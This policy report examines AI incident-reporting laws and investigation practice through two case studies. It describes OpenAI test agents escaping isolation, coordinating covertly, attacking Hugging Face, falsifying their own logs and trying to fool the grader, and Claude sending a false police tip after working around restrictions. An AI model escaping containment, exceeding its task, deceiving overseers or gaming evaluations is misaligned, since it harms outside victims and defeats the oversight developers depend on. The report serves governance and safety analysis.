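A security breach is unauthorised access to a computer system, whether or not AI is involved. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, and it can exist for years before anyone does. In July 2026 Hugging Face suffered a security breach. It was also an AI incident for OpenAI, because OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted bounds. The flaws they exploited would have been vulnerabilities even if no agent had found them. If OpenAI's staff had spotted the danger and stopped the test in time, the event would have been a near miss.

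California and New York define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same words (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the statute; New York State Senate's *S. 8828*). New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its code of practice sets the deadlines, which Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*.

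| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; a catastrophe with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches |
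| Events without such harm | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Same | No general duty to report near misses |
| Link to the model | Varies by category | Same | Direct or indirect; under the code, a reasonable suspicion is enough |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Disputed for unreleased models |
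| First report | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Timeline, harm, chain of events, the model's role, root cause, corrective actions |
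| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

New York's reporting deadline is harder to delay than California's. Suppose a company's engineers see suspicious traffic on 1 June, and the company concludes on 20 July that its agents caused a reportable incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 July and has until 4 August to report it. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period might have started weeks earlier, if the engineers already had enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident had happened.

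### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's categories require harm, and they did not apply because nobody had died or been injured and the financial damage was limited. The only remaining category covers deceptive models, and it has several conditions.

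The first is that the model used deception against its developer. Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

The second condition excludes tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. So the incident arguably meets this condition too.

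The last condition, that the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, which fairly describes what happened. But such conduct counts only if it threatens harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the incident meets the condition because agents able to do this to Hugging Face might do far worse elsewhere, or that it doesn't because the same is true of almost any advance in AI.

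California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. A deputy director told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The office did not specify in either statement which condition the attack failed to meet. The hearing took place before the investigators published their findings about the faked logs, so the office may have reached its view without the best evidence of deception.

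Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether its model was deceptive, or what the event implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. The law requires a report only after those questions are answered, even though the report might be what prompts an investigation.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The attack fits the EU's list better because the code of practice has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The deadline for reporting these is five days. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI was legally required to send it, since the company may have wanted to stay on good terms with a regulator that would soon be able to fine it.

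### The false tip in Philadelphia

Smaller incidents are even less likely to be reportable. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

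In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and a report in The Business Times. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip would not meet California's definition, or New York's once that law applies, because it injured nobody and the model deceived the police, not its developer. The model was also a Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, so it may have used too little computing power in training to count as a "frontier model", and SB 53 only encourages reports about models below that line. Under the EU rules, a tip that went straight to spam is hardly serious harm, though it might have been if officers had acted on it and questioned an innocent person.

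A shorter deadline would not have removed the whole delay, because every deadline in the table depends on what the developer knows. A company that doesn't check its agents' transcripts for two months can still report on time. To shorten the time before a developer finds out, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents, or at least treat developers as knowing what reasonable monitoring would have revealed.

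Even a single spam message may be worth a regulator's time if it involved working around a restriction, because OpenAI's agents also did that, with much worse results. A regulator that had seen several minor cases might have asked about internet access during testing before a serious one occurred.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU reporting rules. The incidents of 2026 provide a reason for each.

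1. Require developers to report near misses. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a harmful incident, without a victim.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.
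3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. When an investigation is voluntary, the company can limit its scope, as OpenAI did.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that someone who finds an agent in their systems can learn who is responsible for it. Mission Local notes that a Reuters report in September linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.
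5. Specify which data developers must preserve. SB 53 has no rule about keeping transcripts. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general had to write to the company and tell it to keep everything related to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. One proposed standard, described in TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, lists nine kinds of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals.
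6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. Without them, the companies that look hardest for problems may face the most lawsuits.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry. Otherwise a second developer can repeat a mistake that the regulator already has on file.

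The first recommendation would matter most in California, where the law already covers internal use but usually requires physical harm or a catastrophe. The second matters more in the EU, where lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models.

San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that in 2025 California lawmakers narrowed a duty to report hacking to cases where someone was physically hurt. New York's bill at the time covered incidents that had only the potential to cause serious harm, but later amendments adopted California's definition.

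In August, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the catastrophe threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents. The lower threshold alone would probably not have made either the Hugging Face attack or the false tip reportable, because neither hurt anyone. The loss-of-control rule could have covered both, depending on how the final text defines loss of control.

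### The case against wider reporting

#### Volume and cost

If the law required a report whenever an agent exceeded its instructions, regulators could receive far more reports than they could read. In Zhang's study of coding agents, about 2% of sessions involved an attempt to evade monitoring. At that rate, a developer with a million sessions a day would have to file 20,000 reports daily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping disclosure rules burden companies and may not produce much useful information. He would limit reports to critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

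Arnold and Llerena propose to reduce the reporting burden by varying how much a company must report, and when. The most severe events would need a quick report, while less urgent ones could go into periodic summaries that cover many cases. During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice and provide details later. Arnold and Llerena would also favour events the government could learn from, such as those involving unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, and drop a category once people understand it well. This seems workable, but it requires a regulator with the authority to change the rules and staff who can tell which events are surprising.

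Another compromise is to keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but could choose whether to report the rest. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fully voluntary federal hub and estimated its cost at $10–25 million a year. A voluntary hub would be cheap, but the government would depend on companies' goodwill to learn of the near misses that are easiest to conceal.

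#### Legal exposure

Companies have good reason to worry that a candid report will help someone sue them. After OpenAI published its account in July, California's attorney general opened an investigation and then subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the attorney general sued, alleging that poor safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). Another California office had already said that OpenAI didn't have to report the incident.

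Silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. But a near miss has no victim to raise the alarm, so a company that keeps quiet about one will probably get away with it. Jeanmarie argues that reporting can reduce legal risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on what it learned can show a court that it behaved reasonably. That helps a company that fixed the problem much more than one whose report proves it knew about a danger and carried on.

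Mandatory reports can also come close to forced confessions, and an engineer who fears prosecution may be reluctant to write down what went wrong. SB 53 makes this worse by requiring the company to state why an incident qualifies. To report an incident in the deception category, the company would have to write that its model had deceived it in a way that increased catastrophic risk, so its lawyers would have a strong incentive to decide that the incident didn't qualify. The company wouldn't have to make such an admission if the duty to report were triggered by a plainer fact, such as an agent entering someone else's system without permission.

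#### Safe harbours and the aviation model

The best-known safe harbour protects American pilots. A pilot who makes a mistake can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report and returns proof of filing to the pilot. The FAA can still record a violation that it later discovers by other means, but it generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

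Croxton and colleagues want NIST to collect AI incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, because NIST works closely with companies and doesn't enforce rules against them. California and New York currently keep reporting less separate from enforcement. Both exempt incident reports from public records laws, but California's emergency office may pass them to other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the company.

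Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the model or the test could easily identify the company. A safe harbour would therefore have to rely more on limiting how the government can use a report than on hiding who sent it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protection from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith.

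If legislators copied aviation's exclusions, a developer could get protection for reporting a near miss but not for an attack that harmed another company. This seems reasonable, since the victim of an attack has a claim to compensation that a regulator shouldn't give away. Legislators would also have to decide what happens when a company reports a near miss and then lets the same thing happen again.

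### Other ways to find out

Victims can alert the government without the developer's cooperation, and Hugging Face did so publicly before OpenAI came forward. But victims have to notice the incident first. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their system and filtered it out as spam. A victim may also not know which company's agent was responsible.

Employees may know about an incident long before anyone outside the company. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who notices strange traffic from a test might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's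 *Toward a Federal Framework*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* found in a survey that many insiders don't know what rights they have.

Researchers, journalists and government testers find incidents too, but they look where they have access or a lead. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its emergency office. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so an outsider with good evidence has no guarantee that an official will read it.

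Public databases of AI incidents collect cases that other people have already found. Croxton and colleagues note that two of them, the independent AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, take most of their cases from the media and probably capture a small fraction of the total. CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* adds that these databases rely heavily on volunteers and inconsistent donations. The OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, but a count based on news stories also rises when journalists become more interested in AI. The databases can help a regulator spot patterns, but they are unlikely to include a near miss that happened during a private test.

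### When the report leaves something out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing that part clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the full footage. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. Cruise later paid that agency a $1.5 million penalty. Under an agreement with federal prosecutors,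 it also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

Cruise had reported the collision, so a regulator that only counted reports would have found nothing missing. The department learned the truth because it could compare accounts with another agency and then check them against video of what the car had done.

An AI regulator would have more trouble checking a similar report. Under SB 53, a developer has to give only a short description of the incident, and if it later learns more, it "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and build its ability to assess companies' claims. Transcripts are the nearest equivalent to Cruise's video, but at OpenAI the agents had falsified some of their own logs, so even an honest developer could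 unknowingly send the government a false account.

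## How an incident is investigated

Once a public body knows that an incident has happened, it has to find out what took place and why. Investigators of plane crashes, factory explosions and computer break-ins work in much the same way, and an AI investigation needs the same steps:

1. Secure the evidence before anyone deletes, overwrites or repairs it.
2. Fix the sequence of events: who or what did which thing, and when.
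3. Test rival explanations of the cause, if possible by recreating the conditions and changing one at a time.
4. Examine the safeguards and find out why they failed.
5. Recommend changes, both to the company and to others who run the same risk.
6. Follow up to check that the changes happened and that they work.

Securing the evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. A company that finds an intruder in its systems wants to wipe and rebuild the affected machines, which is sensible but destroys evidence. Someone investigating an AI incident also needs the exact instructions, tools, time limits and software used in the incident, because nobody can recreate the event from the model's weights alone.

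Investigators protect a digital record by copying it and calculating a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the copy. A matching hash doesn't show that the original record was true, which matters if an AI agent could have tampered with its own logs before the copy was made.

### Causes and blame

Suppose an engineer sees an alert about an agent and lets the test continue. An investigator looking for causes asks why that decision seemed reasonable, and looks at what the alert showed, who had the authority to stop the test, and what the consequences of stopping it would have been. If the company only wants to assign blame, it can decide the engineer was careless and fire them, but the next person on duty could then make the same decision for the same reasons.

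Mixing the two makes witnesses afraid to speak, which matters most when no other record exists. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Boeing had no record of its staff removing and refitting the panel at the factory, and it had recorded over the security video. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore depended on the workers' memories. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, warned senators that focusing on the names of front-line workers could discourage them from talking to investigators.

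Someone still has to determine blame, since victims deserve compensation and some conduct is criminal. The usual solution is to give that job to a separate body, which gathers its own evidence. No American or European body had the job of finding causes after the Hugging Face incident. The subpoenas and EU information requests that followed came from authorities that could also sue or fine the company.

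### The warnings before the attack

The agents in OpenAI's hacking test were supposed to work in isolation. They got out through flaws in supporting software, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

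Two reports came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety organisations. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the outside team's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report covers a longer period and is the source of the information about the missed warnings.

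| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
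| 4–6 July | A shared internal service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
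| 19–20 July | Another alert led to stolen credentials that matched the ones in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The timeline gives the decisions but few of the reasons for them. It would help to know whether the staff on call on 27 June had heard about the May sightings, and who judged on 7 July that the repairs were good enough. OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing its processes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report lacks self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture.

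### The terms of the outside investigation

The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their investigation in unusual detail. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, rather than the two days OpenAI had originally planned.

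They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of the hacking test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. (Fortune gives 7 to 13 July, the period that almost all of the evidence came from.) OpenAI chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These dates are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the May warnings and the days up to 19 July, when agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems.

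The team could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to hand over.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though the team kept the right to describe the general terms of the investigation. The team's private version directly quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions. One of the noted redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which anyone looking for causes would want to know.

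The team took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### How fuller evidence changed the findings

On the first visit, which began on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave the team about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. The team asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts. It also got the full set of 1.2 million entries, but only late on the last day. The team warned in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

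The number of entries overstates how much the agents wrote, because they split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the pieces, the team had a little over 70,000 messages and files. Over the three visits, the team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together.

On 3 August the team proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and chose to proceed with the existing data as long as the report described the gaps. So on the second visit the team measured the gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, they would include the author of every message.

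Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team found the author of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

The missing 70% was probably not a random selection, because OpenAI had assembled the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Such a search tends to find the agents that carried out the break-in and miss some of those that organised other agents or worked on something else.

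For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied the transcript of every agent it could find that had used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent in the set. They could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper confidence bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, so the sample supports "over 95%" but only just supports "well over".

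The test would miss an agent that read the board but never wrote on it, because that agent would leave no message to trace. It could also miss communication through other channels, which some agents used, though the team's searches suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

The fuller data changed the findings. The team could now see who had written and read each message, so they could work out how the large joint projects had developed. They discovered that agents had falsified some of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that a word they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

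### Lost and falsified records

Even the final set of transcripts was incomplete. Restarts in some of the agents' working environments had erased recent activity, perhaps 3–4% of the record, and other transcripts ended early. Given these gaps, the team estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The team reconstructed them from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting each from the known times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and the worst was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because it mostly covers stretches where agents saw the time often. An error of a few hours can reverse the order of two events and make an agent that followed others look like the instigator.

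In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the team found results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases were small, obvious experiments. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic grader, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The true share could be higher, because skilful falsification would be harder to find. The team argues that it would probably have seen some half-successful attempts if any agent had managed to falsify a record on a large scale. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents made gradual progress and left traces of it.

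OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The transcripts with false entries came from OpenAI, so either the company was referring to different logs or one of the two accounts is wrong. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

A similar doubt applies to the copy of the message board, which may be missing messages that agents deleted. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The team saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July, when deletion would have been easiest.

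An investigator's best protection against altered records is a second record that the agent could not reach, such as the victim's logs or the company's records of network traffic. Developers can also send each log entry straight to storage where nobody can change it. An outside record would have shown whether a command in a transcript really ran, though neither measure would have recovered what the restarts wiped.

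### An analyst that had taken part

Most transcripts were extremely long, and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check.

Sol made some ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The team was more worried by its judgement of the agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had Sol review the case again, it suggested that the first summary may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.

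Wijk and colleagues caught no outright lies but could not rule them out. That uncertainty matters more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans than for the number of messages on the board, which doesn't depend much on Sol's opinion. The deception finding rests on Sol's searches of the transcripts, and it is also the finding that a model sympathetic to the agents would be most likely to get wrong.

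AI models may also refuse to help investigators. OpenAI's filters against hacking hindered the team's analysis until the company switched them off. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused a large part of Hugging Face's response work during the attack, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Competing explanations

The two reports agree on much of the cause. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, the agents kept trying anyway, and the message board let them combine their efforts. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, but this seldom stopped them. The team found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

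The reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in learning how the grader worked so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the grader or access to it as a reason. This was the main motive for around 60, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Sol sorted the agents by motive, and the team had no time to check the results closely.

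The difference affects how to prevent another incident. If the agents were trying to get the answers, the developer should store the answers more securely. If the agents were trying to fool the grader, securing the answers would do little, and the developer should remove impossible tasks or change how it grades them.

OpenAI provides the best evidence about the impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work, and an agent with an impossible task presumably works for longer. The impossible tasks may therefore have driven agents to cheat, or only given them more time to find the board.

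An experiment could separate these explanations. Investigators could give the research model long tasks that it can solve and short ones that it can't, and see which lead to more cheating. They could also tell some agents truthfully how the grader works. The outside team couldn't do any of this because OpenAI had blocked access to the model.

Only OpenAI has investigated where the behaviour came from. It found that during training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for completing tasks by forbidden means, which taught it to do so again. In one of the training runs that produced the model, attempts to get around its environment became more common, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents. This explanation is plausible and doesn't flatter the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it against the training records.

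### What the team could not examine

The agreement with OpenAI excluded:

- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, including whether the filters it had switched off would have stopped the attack
- the full extent of the break-ins, at OpenAI and elsewhere
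- OpenAI's own investigation and the remedies it planned.

The outside team therefore did most of the second of an investigation's six steps and part of the third. OpenAI did the other four itself.

OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation of test environments, automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company claims that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but it made this judgement after it knew what to look for. Its staff had also received an alert two weeks before the attack, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision, though the 30-minute rule might have.

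### Whether it was independent

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objects that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Readers on the forum LessWrong made similar complaints in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. Another argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it, and asked for investigators to have access like the NTSB's.

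The team addresses part of this criticism in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write that this influenced some decisions in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages it affected. An investigator with a legal right to examine future incidents would have had much less reason to worry about companies' reactions.

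OpenAI did more than it had to. It invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate, and supplied more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. Without the outside report, the public would not know about the 96 falsified transcripts. Still, Jackson and Ford quote Cotra, who benefited from this cooperation, as saying that outside investigations shouldn't depend on companies volunteering. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account from Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

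### Two American boards

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates all civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, enter the site of an accident and inspect a company's records, and a federal court can enforce its demands. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general decides that the accident may have been an intentional crime. A similar board for AI would need a clearer rule, because after an AI agent breaks into a computer system, it can take weeks to learn whether any person intended the break-in.

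The board depends heavily on the companies involved, since nobody knows an aircraft better than its manufacturer. It makes them "parties" to the investigation, and they lend it their engineers. They can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They may propose conclusions but don't help decide the probable cause. The board can punish parties that break its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from a crash investigation for releasing information too early, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about the blown-out panel after the company discussed the case with reporters.

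OpenAI could have played a similar role in an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Its researchers would have explained the data, much as they did to the outside team, but the board would have chosen the questions and the dates.

Federal law also bars anyone from using the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for a company to help investigators. Victims can still use the underlying facts, and prosecutors can still bring charges. Such a rule wouldn't have prevented California's lawsuit against OpenAI, but it would have let the company speak a little more freely to investigators.

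The NTSB's timeline suits AI badly. Its final reports usually take one to two years, and by then a frontier developer may have replaced the AI model involved several times. An AI board would have to rely more on early findings and urgent recommendations, which the NTSB also issues.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a closer match in subject but much weaker, because it could only ask for evidence. It was a panel of officials and private security experts, set up under a 2021 executive order to review major cyberattacks. It could still be blunt when a company cooperated. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' email, and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct a public explanation of how the hackers might have obtained a crucial key.

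But the board could not compel companies to answer its questions, and no law guaranteed its existence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Congress could address both weaknesses in an AI board by creating it through a statute that gives its members fixed terms and lets it issue subpoenas.

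### What a public investigator would have needed

A public investigator looking into the Hugging Face incident would have needed something different at each step.

1. **Evidence.** The investigator would have needed the power to order several companies to preserve their records at once. Nobody connected OpenAI with the attack until 20 July, so the first order would have gone to Hugging Face and the second, on that date, to OpenAI. OpenAI began to wipe and rebuild compromised machines soon after it discovered the connection. An investigator would have wanted copies first, if making them didn't prolong the danger. The order should also have covered the weights, the training records, the agents' instructions and settings, the security alerts, and staff messages about them.

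2. **Sequence.** The investigator would have needed to search OpenAI's data directly, from the first sign of the behaviour in spring until the company had contained it. Direct access would have made it possible to start with a complete set of transcripts, or at least to test for completeness on the first day. To check for falsified records, the investigator would also have needed logs from Hugging Face and from the other outside services that the agents had used.

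3. **Causes.** To test the competing explanations, the investigator would have had to run the research model in a secure facility, with the option to change its tasks, time limits and instructions. This would have been expensive. Hundreds of agents influenced one another in the incident, so a single repeat might involve hundreds of agents running for days, and a fair comparison needs several repeats. Smaller experiments could still show how one agent reacts to an impossible task. The investigator would also have needed the training records, to check OpenAI's account of where the behaviour came from.

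4. **Safeguards.** The most useful witnesses would have been the staff who handled the alert of 27 June and those who approved the return to testing on 7 July. The investigator would have needed the power to summon them, and they would have needed some assurance that their answers wouldn't be used to punish them. Internal messages from those days would help to correct their memories. OpenAI also hired a security company, CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. Companies can sometimes claim that such work is legally privileged, so the investigator could not have counted on seeing it.

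5. **Recommendations.** The investigator would have needed the final say over the text. OpenAI should see a draft, because it can spot mistakes and identify trade secrets, but someone else should decide what to remove. The NTSB can publish even a trade secret if safety requires it, after it has notified the company. Some of the recommendations would have gone to other organisations, for example to ask the creators of the hacking test to remove its impossible tasks.

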